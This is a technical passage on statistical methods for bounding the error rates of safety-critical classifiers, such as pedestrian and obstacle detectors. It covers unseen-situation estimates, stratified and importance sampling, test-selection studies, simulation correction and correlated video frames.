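The detector's overall recall was 65 percent, but it did poorly in fog. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22 people. Herd and colleagues use this case to illustrate situations where recall seems adequate and only the evidence is thin, but recall this low hardly seems adequate. If the 22 were independent, even the exact 95 percent upper bound on recall would be only 42 percent. Several of them may have appeared in the same image, which would weaken this conclusion. Either way, the two remedies that Herd and colleagues suggest, more testing in fog or a ban on operating in it, are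 reasonable. They had only one instance of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Their formula still gives a recall of 33 percent for that case, mostly because of the prior.

When Herd and colleagues averaged recall over all situations, weighted by frequency, they got 65.3 percent again. They had to, because the frequencies came from the same images, and weighting each situation by its share of a sample reproduces the sample average. The weighted average becomes useful when the frequencies come from the place where the classifier will be used. On a route where 20 percent of pedestrians appear in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest on clear days, the same estimates give a recall of 57 percent.

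The combined estimate has about 21 times the uncertainty of the simple estimate, and Herd and colleagues conclude that the simple estimate can be overconfident. They are right if someone applies it to a foggy morning or to a city with a different climate. But if testers sample people independently from the mix of situations in deployment, the total number of misses follows the binomial distribution, and the exact bound already accounts for random variation in which situations are sampled.

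Small recording errors can also distort the estimates for rare situations. Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some of the clear-day evidence to other situations and judged the method robust to moderate mistakes of this kind. By their formula, however, wrongly recording 1 percent of the clear-day evidence as fog at dawn or dusk would raise the estimated recall for that situation from 25 to 51 percent. The uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the wrong estimate would look more reliable.

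In its general form, CUBICS calculates the frequency of a situation by multiplying the frequencies of its separate conditions, which underestimates how often related conditions occur together, such as fog and dawn. It gives old evidence as much weight as new evidence, even if the classifier's performance has since changed. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the overall figure leaves out every situation that nobody has met or thought of.

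### Dividing the input space into cells

Someone has to name the situations in CUBICS. Dong and colleagues instead divide the input space itself into small cells and calculate the error probability as

λ = Σ Op_i · λ_i,

where Op_i is the probability that the next input falls into cell i and λ_i is the classifier's error probability within that cell. This is the sum from the driving example with thousands of cells in place of three situations. For images, a cell contains one picture and all versions of it whose pixels differ only slightly.

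Dong and colleagues make the cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same true label. They measure the smallest distance between instances with different labels and choose a cell size below it. They can then test a cell without further labelling by generating random inputs inside it and counting how many of the classifier's answers differ from the cell's label. They estimate Op_i from how densely the recorded data lie around the cell.

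Many cells contain no recorded instance and therefore have no label. Dong and colleagues run the classifier on random inputs from such a cell and take its most frequent answer as the true label, assuming that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. This is the weakest point of the method, because a classifier that is wrong throughout an empty cell appears to make no errors there. Dong and colleagues are more cautious about cells whose recorded instances have different labels, and count every answer in them as wrong.

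In one artificial problem, with points in a square divided into 62,500 cells, the classifier got 1.8 percent of ordinary test instances wrong, but the method's upper bound at 97.5 percent confidence was 0.49 percent. In another with sparser data, the figures were 8.0 and 0.83 percent. The empty cells are a more likely explanation for the low estimates than the one Dong and colleagues give, which is that the classifiers are robust to small changes in the input. If the test instances follow the operational profile, the test error and the method estimate the same λ, so robustness should not make them differ. The published bounds also follow from the published variances only if those are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the first bound should be about 0.9 percent, still only half the test error.

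Real images have far too many cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the frequencies in this smaller space and test a random selection of cells. They used this version for a simulated underwater vehicle that must recognise pipes, barrels and its docking cage. Their bound ignores the uncertainty in the frequencies and in the error rates of individual cells, because they assume the random choice of cells matters more. It also requires data that follow the operational profile, although they note that developers usually balance their training data across classes. An authority would have to accept all these assumptions, whereas a random sample of correctly labelled inputs from the place of use supports the ordinary bound without them.

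### Situations nobody has recorded

Records can also show how much they are probably missing. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Suppose a log contains n independent inputs, and f₁ situations occur in it exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next input belongs to a situation missing from the log is

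f₁/n.

We can see why by removing one input from the log at random. Its situation would be new to the remaining log only if it occurred once in the whole log, and the chance of picking such an input is f₁/n.

If a log of 10,000 independent inputs contains 40 situations that each occurred only once, such as a flooded underpass or a herd of sheep, about 0.4 percent of future inputs will belong to situations not in the log. If the classifier in the driving example misclassified all of those inputs, they would add about 0.4 percentage points to its error rate, more than twice the 0.185 percent from the three known situations. If it misclassified 5 percent of them, as it does in rain at night, they would add only 0.02 points.

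Testers can restrict the estimate to dangerous situations. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) describes a version that counts only items from a chosen subset. If 3 of the 40 situations were dangerous, the estimated probability of meeting a new dangerous one is 0.03 percent per input. The estimate covers all unseen situations together, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that most results in this field do not address the probability of each one. For a single situation that experts named beforehand, such as an overturned tanker, testers can use the 3/n rule. If the situation does not occur in 10,000 independent inputs, its frequency is below 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence.

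A safety case needs an upper bound on the unseen probability, but Good-Turing gives only an estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimator's worst-case mean squared error is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. For 10,000 inputs, the worst-case root-mean-square error is therefore about 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate in the example. The error should be much smaller when few situations occur only once, but a general bound must also hold for less favourable logs. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies the same theory to facts that appear only once in a model's training data, gives a bound of exp(−ε²n) on the probability that the unseen probability exceeds its expected value by ε or more. At 95 percent confidence and with 10,000 inputs, this allows an excess of 1.7 percentage points.

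Testers can get a much tighter bound by freezing the list of known situations and collecting new inputs. Each new input either belongs to a listed situation or doesn't, so the exact binomial bound applies. If 2,995 new independent inputs all belong to listed situations, the probability that an input belongs to an unlisted situation is at most 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Someone only has to check whether each input's situation is on the list, so the inputs don't need labels for the classifier's task.

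Both methods depend on how finely the testers distinguish situations. If the list contains only "dry" and "rain", a flood counts as rain and nothing will ever be new. The opposite problem, too fine a division, affects *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026), which extends the idea from unseen situations to rarely seen ones by calculating the total probability of states with fewer than a given number of records. For wearable sensors that recognise activities such as walking, they split 14 activities by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement into 44 and then 78 states, and the total probability of poorly covered states rose. With a still finer division, about 95 percent of the probability lay in states with fewer than five records. They found the same for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis.

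The 95 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a division fine enough to make every record unique would give 100 percent for any data set. The calculation also uses the observed shares as probabilities, so it gives unseen states zero probability, whereas Good-Turing estimates their total probability. The figure would be more informative if the classifier's error rate differed between states, but Pal and colleagues did not require this when they chose the division.

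Consecutive video frames can make a log look more complete than it is. If a car films a flooded underpass for ten seconds, the log contains hundreds of frames of it, so the situation is not counted in f₁ even though the car met it only once. If every encounter is filmed this way, f₁ and the estimate are both zero, however many situations are missing. Testers therefore have to count encounters instead of frames.

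## How the choice of test instances changes the bound

Recording images from a moving car costs little, but labelling them is expensive. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* that in medicine a single label may require a biopsy. Testers therefore often have far more recordings than they can label and must choose which to label. In the driving example, 90 percent of the inputs come from clear days, 9 percent from rain by day and 1 percent from rain at night, and the error rates are 0.1, 0.5 and 5 percent respectively. Suppose the testers have millions of unlabelled images from the place of use, sorted by weather and time of day, and can afford 10,000 labels.

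### Random and stratified samples

In simple random sampling, every recorded image has the same chance of selection. The estimate is the observed error rate k/n, and its variance is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true error rate. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and p. In the example, it is 0.043 percent. The exact binomial bound applies without adjustment. The main weakness is that only about 100 of the 10,000 images show rain at night, so the testers learn little about the conditions where the classifier does worst.

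In stratified sampling, the testers draw a fixed number of images at random from each situation, or stratum. Write W_h for the share of situation h among all inputs, p_h for its error rate, n_h for the number of images drawn from it and k_h for the errors among them. Then

estimate = Σ W_h · k_h / n_h

variance = Σ W_h² · p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h.

If the sample has the same mix as the inputs (9,000, 900 and 100 images), the standard error falls only from 0.0430 to 0.0427 percent. Stratifying this way removes only the variation between situations, and when errors are rare, nearly all of the variation is within each situation.

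Neyman allocation, which gives the lowest overall variance, makes n_h proportional to W_h · √(p_h(1 − p_h)). It shifts labels towards situations with more errors and lowers the standard error to 0.037 percent. Simple random sampling would need about 13,500 labels to match it. The formula requires the error rates that the test is meant to measure, so testers have to guess them. A moderately wrong guess raises the standard error only slightly. For example, if they guess that the classifier gets 0.01 percent of clear-day images wrong when the true rate is 0.1 percent, the standard error is 0.042 percent.

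The table compares five designs. Both bounds are at 95 percent confidence, and the last column assumes the classifier gets about 5 percent of the rainy-night images wrong.

| Design | Clear day | Rain by day | Rain at night | Standard error, overall | Overall bound with no errors | Bound for rain at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 9,000 | about 900 | about 100 | 0.043% | 0.030% | about 10% |
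| Same mix as the inputs | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | 0.043% | 0.030% | 10.2% |
| Neyman allocation | 7,694 | 1,717 | 589 | 0.037% | 0.035% | 6.7% |
| Same mix, plus 2,000 of rain at night | 7,200 | 720 | 2,080 | 0.041% | 0.037% | 5.9% |
| Equal numbers | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,334 | 0.051% | 0.081% | 5.7% |

Equal numbers give the worst overall estimate but the best bound for rain at night. The enriched sample in the fourth row comes close to that bound and still has a slightly lower standard error than simple random sampling, so it is a good choice for testers who need both figures. Its weakness is that the extra images have to be a random draw from rainy nights in the same place. If they come from another city or a collection of difficult scenes, the measured error rate applies only to that city or collection. The weights W_h also have to be correct, and any uncertainty about them uses up part of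 δ.

### Why the binomial bound fails for weighted samples

The exact binomial bound gives every error the same weight. When a test has equal numbers of images from each situation, clear days make up a third of the sample but 90 percent of the inputs in use, so an error on a clear day has to count 2.7 times and an error in rain at night only 0.03 times. A classifier that gets 0.035 percent of clear-day images wrong and makes no other mistakes has an overall error rate of 0.0315 percent. In 31 percent of tests, it will classify all 3,333 clear-day images correctly, and a tester who applies the plain formula to the 10,000 error-free images will report a bound of 0.030 percent. The bound is therefore below the true error rate in 31 percent of tests, though it is supposed to be too low in at most 5 percent.

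If the sample has the same mix as the inputs, the plain formula remains valid. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 that fixing the shares in this way can only make a misleadingly low error count less likely. If the mix differs, the testers can correct it by discarding images. They keep all the clear-day images, a random tenth of the rainy-day images and a random one in 90 of the rainy-night images. The remaining images, about 3,700, have the right mix, and with no errors they give the 0.081 percent in the table. The testers must discard images only once, before they see any results. They can still use every rainy-night image for the separate bound on that situation. When some errors occur, it can be worth using a more laborious method that searches all combinations of error rates for the highest overall rate compatible with the weighted estimate.

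Importance sampling extends the idea from a few situations to single images. If an image x occurs in use with probability p(x) and the testers select it with probability q(x), each error gets the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). With e(x) equal to 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and θ for the overall error probability,

estimate = (1/n) · Σ w(x_i) · e(x_i)

variance = (1/n) · (Σ p(x) · w(x) · e(x) − θ²),

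where the first sum runs over the sample and the second over all possible inputs. The estimate is right on average because an image that the testers select half as often as it occurs counts double. The second formula shows when the method works. Only errors contribute to the sum, each multiplied by its weight, so the estimate is precise if the testers select most errors more often than they occur. A few errors with large weights can ruin it.

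Testers usually select images using the classifier's own confidence score. Suppose they label 9,000 images from the 5 percent with the lowest confidence and 1,000 from the other 95 percent. If all the errors are among the low-confidence images, the standard error drops to 0.010 percent, less than a quarter of its value under simple random sampling. If the classifier makes a fifth of its errors with high confidence, the standard error is 0.060 percent, and each high-confidence error in the sample adds 0.095 percentage points to the estimate, half the true rate.

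Tests that find no confident errors are more dangerous, and they make up 68 percent of all tests in this example. They give an estimate of about 0.148 percent, and the normal approximation gives an upper bound of 0.163 percent, which is below the true error rate of 0.185 percent. The testers could not tell from the results that the bound is too low. Exact bounds for the two groups, with half of δ for each, add up to 0.52 percent. This combined bound is valid, but it is nearly twice the 0.27 percent that simple random sampling gives with 18 errors, about the expected number.

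Testers can guard against large weights by selecting half of the images purely at random, so that no weight exceeds 2. Experience from content moderation supports this precaution. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a production system that selects posts partly by a risk score and finds 6 to 11 times as many violations among the same number of labels. When the score got worse, the estimates remained right on average but varied more. Relying too heavily on the score also made the estimates worse.

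### Label-saving selection for neural networks

Li and colleagues tried two ways of choosing images to label, with samples of 35 to 180 images and 50 repetitions at each size. One stratifies by the confidence of the network's predictions. It draws 20 percent of the sample from the 80 percent of images with the highest confidence, 40 percent from the next 10 percent, and 40 percent from the 10 percent with the lowest. For three networks that read handwritten digits, this gave an estimate with 0.20 to 0.38 times the variance of simple random sampling. Li and colleagues then trained networks on data with swapped labels, for example with every 8 labelled as 0 and every 0 as 8. For these networks, stratifying gave 2.9 to 3.8 times the variance of simple random sampling.

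These factors are about what the variance formula predicts for a network whose confidence is uninformative. If the error rate is the same in all three groups, the variance relative to simple random sampling is

0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25.

People test a classifier in a new place because it may not fit that place, and Li and colleagues point out that its confidence can't be trusted when it doesn't fit.

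Their second method selects images so that the activity in the network's last hidden layer has about the same distribution in the sample as in all the recordings. Across 20 experiments, the variance of its estimates was between 0.38 and 0.71 times that of simple random sampling, which on average saves about half the labels. The saving was smallest for the most accurate network, which classified 98.7 percent of images correctly, and a safety-critical classifier should be more accurate than that. The method doesn't give each image a known chance of selection, so there is no general guarantee that its estimates are right on average, although Li and colleagues describe them as unbiased.

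Later experiments gave reason for doubt. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, found that the method's estimates for one network began to diverge as the number of labels rose from 200 to 800. Their own method, DeepEST, looks for errors while it estimates. It selects the first image at random. At each later step, it makes another purely random selection with probability 0.2, and otherwise favours images that a risk score marks as suspicious, once the sample already contains a suspicious one. If the step selects image i with probability q_i, the estimate at that step is

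(errors found so far + e_i / q_i) / N,

where N is the number of recorded images. The final estimate is the average over all steps. Because a fifth of the selections are random, no error can count more than five times as much as it would in simple random sampling.

Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five combinations of network and data set, with 200 labels and 30 repetitions. For one digit-reading network, which got 95 of 10,000 images wrong, the version that relies on confidence found 45 of these errors on average, while simple random sampling found two. For two of the five networks, this version found less than three times as many errors as simple random sampling, below the range of 5 to 30 times given in the paper's summary. It was also less precise than simple random sampling for all five networks, with a mean squared error 1.2 to 7 times as large. A version that combines confidence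 with distance from the training data did better than simple random sampling for three networks and worse for two.

The same team compared eight methods in *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), testing them on nine classifiers and two networks that steer cars, with 50 to 800 labels. With 200 labels, six of the methods, including simple random sampling, estimated accuracy about equally well. DeepEST did worse, and so did a design that first selects a group of images by risk and then an image within it. This design's estimates jumped whenever the sample included an error that the risk score had not predicted. In three cases they were closer to the truth with 50 labels than with 800, which can only have been luck.

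Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with 17 language models that classify program code, for example by whether it has a security vulnerability. They tried 13 designs, again with 200 labels and 30 repetitions. The best was a stratified design, KCenterHT, which spreads its strata as widely as possible over the range of a risk score and draws at random within each. The table gives the typical distance between the estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. For KCenterHT, this is the median over seven risk scores.

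| Task | Simple random | KCenterHT | Random labels needed to match KCenterHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicated code | 2.5 | 2.1 | about 280 |
| Finding maintenance problems | 3.4 | 2.8 | about 295 |
| Finding vulnerabilities | 3.4 | 3.2 | about 225 |

The gain is modest, and several older methods did worse than simple random sampling. The worst, pivotal sampling, was off by 22 to 26 points on maintenance problems. The cause may be a fault in the program rather than in the design. A given input should have the same chance of selection under pivotal sampling as under another design in the study, so the two should find the same number of errors on average. With confidence as the risk score, the other design found about 100 errors on this task, while pivotal sampling found only 71, fewer than simple random sampling did. Asgari and colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy.

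Active testing, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a second model to predict where the model being tested will fail. Testers label mainly those inputs, and a weighted estimator corrects for the selection. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found that the second model can be smaller than the tested one and needs no updating during the test. They report better estimates with less data than in current practice. They also give a way to estimate the error of the result from a single run, which is useful because a real tester can't repeat the experiment 30 times. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) objects to a competing method because its estimator is not provably unbiased, an objection that would be decisive for a safety case.

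These experiments mostly measure how far estimates are from the true error rate, but a safety case depends on how often an upper bound is too low. The two measures can differ considerably. In the DeepEST study, simple random sampling with few labels often found no errors in a network with an error rate of 0.95 percent. An estimate of zero is less than one percentage point from the true rate, but the exact upper bound for 50 labels without an error is 5.8 percent. For 200 labels without an error, it is still 1.5 percent.

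The experiments also estimate accuracy on a fixed collection of recordings. If testers label half of the collection without selecting any image twice, the variance of the estimate is about half of the usual p(1 − p)/n. This reduction holds only for estimates of accuracy on that collection. The collection is a sample of what the cameras will record in future, so a bound for deployment must not include the reduction.

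Simple random sampling is therefore still the sensible default for an upper bound on the rate of a rare error. Stratifying by conditions such as weather is worthwhile if some of them need their own bound. A risk score can help find errors for retraining, but testers should use it for the bound only with limited weights and an exact calculation.

### Testing to find faults

Frankl and colleagues distinguished two purposes of testing in 1998, as Li and colleagues recount. Debug testing is meant to provoke as many failures as possible so that developers can remove the causes. Operational testing estimates how often the program will fail in use. A good test for one purpose can be a poor test for the other.

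*An Experimentation with Statistical Testing* (Waeselynck and Thévenod-Fosse, 1994) describes tests of software that checks the position of the control rods in a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. The tests used 5,300 random inputs, spread evenly over all possible values. They revealed only 5 of 13 known faults in two versions of the program, all five within the first 633 runs. The paper calls the other 4,667 runs "garbage". They revealed no more faults, but they do help to estimate a failure rate. Since the missed faults caused no failure in 5,300 runs, they would cause one in at most about 0.06 percent of runs with such inputs, at 95 percent confidence. This bound would not apply to the reactor, whose inputs are not spread evenly.

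A test on edge cases gives no useful limit on the overall error rate unless the testers know how often such cases occur. Suppose they collect 200 strange scenes, such as a cyclist towing a canoe or a lorry with a road painted on its back, and the classifier gets 40 of them wrong. If such scenes make up one in 1,000 inputs, these errors add 0.02 percentage points to the overall error rate. If they make up one in 100,000, they add 0.0002 points. Nor is 20 percent the error rate for strange scenes in general, because the testers chose these scenes for their difficulty, and other testers would have chosen easier or harder ones.

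A result with no errors has the same limitation. If the classifier gets all 200 scenes right, developers know that it can handle those 200, and perhaps that retraining has fixed an earlier weakness. Adding these 200 successes to the random sample would lower the bound without justification. Errors on edge cases are still valuable because they show developers what to fix, and a single reproducible error can be reason enough to change the system if its consequences are severe.

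To estimate an error rate for an edge case, testers have to turn it into a stratum. They define the condition so that anyone can decide whether an image meets it, estimate from a log how often it occurs, and label a random selection of the images that meet it. Sometimes the log alone is enough to limit how much an edge case can add to the overall error rate. Overturned tankers, for example, can't add more than their share of the inputs, even if the classifier misses every one. Whether that addition is acceptable depends on what happens when the car meets an overturned tanker.

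### Coverage criteria and defect-based test data

Software testers often measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, for example the share of its branches. The justification is that inputs taking the same path tend to succeed or fail together, so one input per path might be enough, but this is only roughly true even of conventional software. For one function of the reactor program, Waeselynck and Thévenod-Fosse built several test sets that all met the same coverage criterion but found between 52 and 83 percent of the planted faults. They recommend exercising each element several times with random inputs. If an element comes up in 1 percent of runs, 688 runs give a 99.9 percent chance of exercising it at least once and exercise it about seven times on average.

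Researchers have applied the idea to neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. Li and colleagues note that a few inputs can be enough to maximize it. Later criteria therefore divide each neuron's output into sections or, as Wiesbrock and Großmann describe, require combinations of features. Guerriero and colleagues cite evidence that a test set's coverage is only weakly related to how many of its inputs the network misclassifies.

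Other criteria count situations instead of neurons, which makes them easier to interpret. If a test set contains no image of rain at night, a coverage report shows the gap, but a low error count does not. One image per situation still gives almost no information about error rates, since a classifier that fails on 5 percent of rainy-night images has a 95 percent chance of getting a single one right. Li and colleagues show that maximising coverage amounts to assuming that all patterns occur equally often. A test set built this way resembles the equal allocation in the driving example, but lacks the weights that would correct it.

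Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, select test data to make a classifier fail. They choose a measure of data quality, such as coverage of weather and lighting combinations, and add images until the measure reaches its target. If the classifier's performance drops, they consider the new images good test data. They then repeat the process with another measure. In their two case studies, on stop signs and railway tracks, measured performance fell as intended.

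This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it makes the false negative rate depend on how hard the testers searched. Two teams could both do good work on the same classifier and report rates of 5 and 30 percent. Neither figure would be an upper limit on the rate in the place of use, because even the more demanding test may lack a common condition in which the classifier fails. A random sample can give such a limit without including every situation. For a bound of 0.1 percent, 2,995 error-free images are enough, however many different situations exist, as long as they are a random draw from the place of use. Sahu and Carlan argue that measuring performance across all real situations would take exponentially large data sets, but this applies to tests that have to include every situation.

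### Correcting simulated images

A simulator can produce a million labelled images of rain at night at little cost, but the classifier may do better or worse on them than on real ones. Testers can correct for this with a smaller real sample. They draw n real images at random, label them, and rebuild each scene in the simulator. They then run the classifier on both versions and record e_i = 1 if it gets the real image wrong and s_i = 1 if it gets the simulated copy wrong. They also run it on N further simulated scenes that follow the same distribution. The corrected estimate is

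(1/N) · Σ s_j + (1/n) · Σ (e_i − s_i).

The first term is the error rate in simulation, and the second is the average difference between reality and simulation. If the simulator makes every scene too easy, the second term is positive and raises the estimate to compensate. The estimate is right on average however poor the simulator is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. In its original form, a machine learning model labels many real cases, and a smaller number of reliable labels are used to correct for the model's mistakes.

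Being right on average does not make the estimate precise. Its variance is approximately

Var(s)/N + Var(e − s)/n.

With a million simulated images, the first part of the variance is negligible. The second part is smaller than the variance of the real sample alone only if more than about half of the errors in simulation also happen on the matching real images. Suppose the classifier has an error rate of 0.185 percent on both real and simulated images, and the testers have 10,000 real images with simulated copies. The standard error from the real images alone is 0.043 percent. If 80 percent of the errors coincide, it falls to 0.028 percent, as if the testers had labelled about 24,000 real images. If only 30 percent coincide, it rises to 0.051 percent. A later version of the method multiplies the simulated results by a factor that testers can set close to zero when the simulator is uninformative.

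The simulated images need to be matching copies of the real ones. If the testers use unrelated simulated images, they learn the average difference between the two error rates, but adding it to the simulated rate only gives back the rate measured on the real images, with some extra noise. Rebuilding thousands of scenes accurately may cost more than labelling further real images.

When errors are rare, the size of the real sample also limits how low the bound can go, however many images the testers simulate. The usual confidence interval for the corrected estimate relies on the normal approximation, which is unreliable when there are few errors. A safer bound adds two upper bounds, one on the error rate in simulation and one on the share of real images that the classifier gets wrong despite getting the simulated copy right. Even if the simulated error rate were known to be zero, the second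 would still be about 3/n for n real images, or 0.1 percent for 3,000 images.

The correction also covers only differences that occur in the real sample. If all the real images come from clear days, testers may learn that the simulator renders sunlight well, but not how well it renders rain. A simulated child running onto a motorway at night may expose a serious weakness in the classifier, but without real images of similar scenes, testers can't tell how often the classifier would miss a real child there.

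## Test instances that depend on each other, and wrong labels

Frames from a video clip of one fallen tree are not independent test instances. If the detector misses the tree in the first frame because the bark looks like the track bed, it will probably miss it in most of the others. The same problem affects slices from one patient's scan and images from one camera with a scratched lens. Drawing the clips at random from the right railway line does not solve it, because frames within a clip still depend on each other.

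### The design effect

Suppose a test has b clips of m frames each, n = bm frames in total, and the detector gets each frame wrong with probability p. The result for one frame, 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, has variance p(1 − p). If the results for any two frames of a clip have correlation ρ, their covariance is ρ · p(1 − p). The variance of the number of errors in a clip is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

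m · p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) · ρ · p(1 − p) = m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the clips are independent of one another, the variance of the observed error rate over all n frames is

p(1 − p)/n · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The bracket equals 1 when the frames are independent. Statisticians call the bracket the design effect, a term from Leslie Kish's work, and *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) applies it to nerve cells from the same subject. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. When errors are rare, ρ is roughly the probability that the detector gets another frame of a clip wrong, given that it got one wrong.

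If the detector makes no errors in 3,000 frames from 100 clips of 30 frames, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 15.5. The frames then count as about 194 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate at 95 percent confidence is 1.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The table gives results for other correlations and for clips ten times as long.

| Correlation within a clip | Effective size, 3,000 frames | Bound | Effective size, 30,000 frames | Bound |
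|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.39% | 971 | 0.31% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.54% | 199 | 1.49% |
| 1 | 100 | 2.95% | 100 | 2.95% |

A clip of any length counts as at most 1/ρ independent frames. At a correlation of 0.5, the 27,000 extra frames carry about as much information as six independent ones. Testers who can label 3,000 frames should therefore spread them over as many clips as possible.

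According to *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the effective sample size matches the variance only approximately and cannot exactly replace the sample size in a guarantee. The difference is small for an error-free test with clips of equal length. If the correlation is known to be 0.5, an exact worst-case calculation gives a bound of 1.55 percent instead of 1.54 percent. The bigger problem is that the correlation is unknown.

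### Why error-free tests cannot reveal the correlation

When a detector makes errors, testers can see whether the errors are concentrated in a few clips. If it makes none, testers cannot estimate the correlation, because the data fit a correlation of 0 as well as a correlation of 1.

Resampling doesn't help with an error-free test either. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the test results and measures how much the error rate varies between them. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compared versions of this method for data with several texts per person. The cluster bootstrap draws people and keeps all their texts, while the hierarchical bootstrap draws people and then draws from each person's texts. The hierarchical version was more accurate when people had written a moderate number of texts and too cautious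 when they had written only a few. But both versions would give a bound of zero for an error-free test, because every sample drawn from it is also error-free.

The correlation between errors within a clip matters here, and it can differ from the correlation between the detector's scores. Testers who measure the scores instead, which they can do without having observed any errors, can therefore get the wrong answer. In one experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, the same 1,000 rows of document data counted as about 217 independent observations for a threshold at the median and about 621 for one at the 95th percentile, because the correlation was weaker for the rarer event. The correlation could be stronger for the rarer event if a detector's scores usually fluctuate from frame to frame but it misses a certain kind of grey boulder every time.

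An earlier version of the detector that made some errors can provide a rough value for ρ. But the new version may fail in different ways, so a safety case should not depend on that value being exact.

### Bounds that do not need the correlation

The simplest remedy is to draw one frame at random from each clip before the test. With 100 clips and no errors, the bound is then 2.95 percent, however strongly the frames within a clip are correlated. If clips differ in length, the testers have to weight them, because frames from long clips are more common in use. The label audit in *CROWD* (2026), a collection of dashcam videos, similarly took at most one segment from each uploaded video. The reviewer checked 225 segments and found no wrong day or night labels, which gives a 95 percent interval from 0 to 1.7 percent for the rate of wrong labels. That interval applies to the audit's mix of continents,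 which differs from the collection's.

Testers can also use all the frames and count a clip as wrong if the detector gets at least one frame wrong. If the clips are equally long, the frame error rate cannot exceed the share of wrong clips. With no errors, this method again gives a bound of 2.95 percent, only about twice the bound for a known correlation of 0.5. The bound becomes too loose when errors are scattered across clips. If 15 clips contain one wrong frame each, the observed frame error rate is 0.5 percent, but the bound on the share of wrong clips is about 22 percent.

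Both methods assume that the clips are independent. If the 100 clips come from ten journeys, and the weather on each journey affects all its clips, the testers may have only ten independent units. Ten journeys without an error give a bound of 26 percent. To choose the unit of analysis before the test, the testers therefore need to ask what the clips have in common, such as a camera, a journey or a season.

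### Allowing for doubt about independence

An assessor may be fairly confident that test results are independent without being certain. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, add this doubt to the worst-case priors of conservative Bayesian inference. In their model, x is the probability of a failure and λ is the probability that another failure follows it. The probability of n results without a failure is

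(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1).

If λ equals x, the results are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. Suppose the detector misses 0.1 percent of frames and λ is 0.9, so that its misses come in runs of ten frames on average. The chance of no misses in 3,000 frames is then 74 percent, compared with 5 percent if the results were independent. If λ is 1, the chance is 99.9 percent however long the test runs, so an error-free result provides almost no evidence that the error rate is low.

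Even slight doubt about whether test instances are independent can eventually outweigh the evidence from testing. The assessor who began with 90 percent confidence in a target of 0.01 percent needed 830 independent error-free instances to claim an error rate of 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If he allows a 1 percent chance of positive dependence, the worst case puts all of that chance on a bad classifier with λ equal to 1. He then needs about 1,010 instances, which is still feasible. His confidence peaks at 98.1 percent after about 4,500 error-free instances, then falls to 92 percent after 20,000 and 38 percent after 50,000.

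The fall is reasonable, though it looks paradoxical. A classifier with an error probability of 0.01 percent should make about five errors in 50,000 independent instances. If it makes none, the assessor has to consider that something is wrong with the test. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may be too easy, or that the procedure for detecting failures may miss them.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows for self-driving vehicles that a few errors can therefore support more confidence than none. Isolated failures rule out the extreme dependence that made the error-free record suspicious, so further successes can raise confidence towards certainty. Each failure still considerably increases the amount of testing needed, and consecutive failures increase it more. The possibility that the software has no faults at all also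 sustains confidence, but this is plausible only for something like a simple reactor protection system, not for a learned classifier.

### Independent and shared label errors

Suppose there are two classes, the classifier is wrong with probability e, the label is wrong with probability w, and both are wrong on the same instance with probability s. When both are wrong they agree, so the probability of a disagreement, which testers count as an error, is

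d = e + w − 2s.

If the two err independently, s equals ew. A classifier with a true error probability of 0.1 percent, tested against labels of which 1 percent are wrong, will disagree with the label on about 1.1 percent of instances, so its measured error rate will be about eleven times the true rate. This overestimate may prevent the developer from getting approval, but it does not endanger the public.

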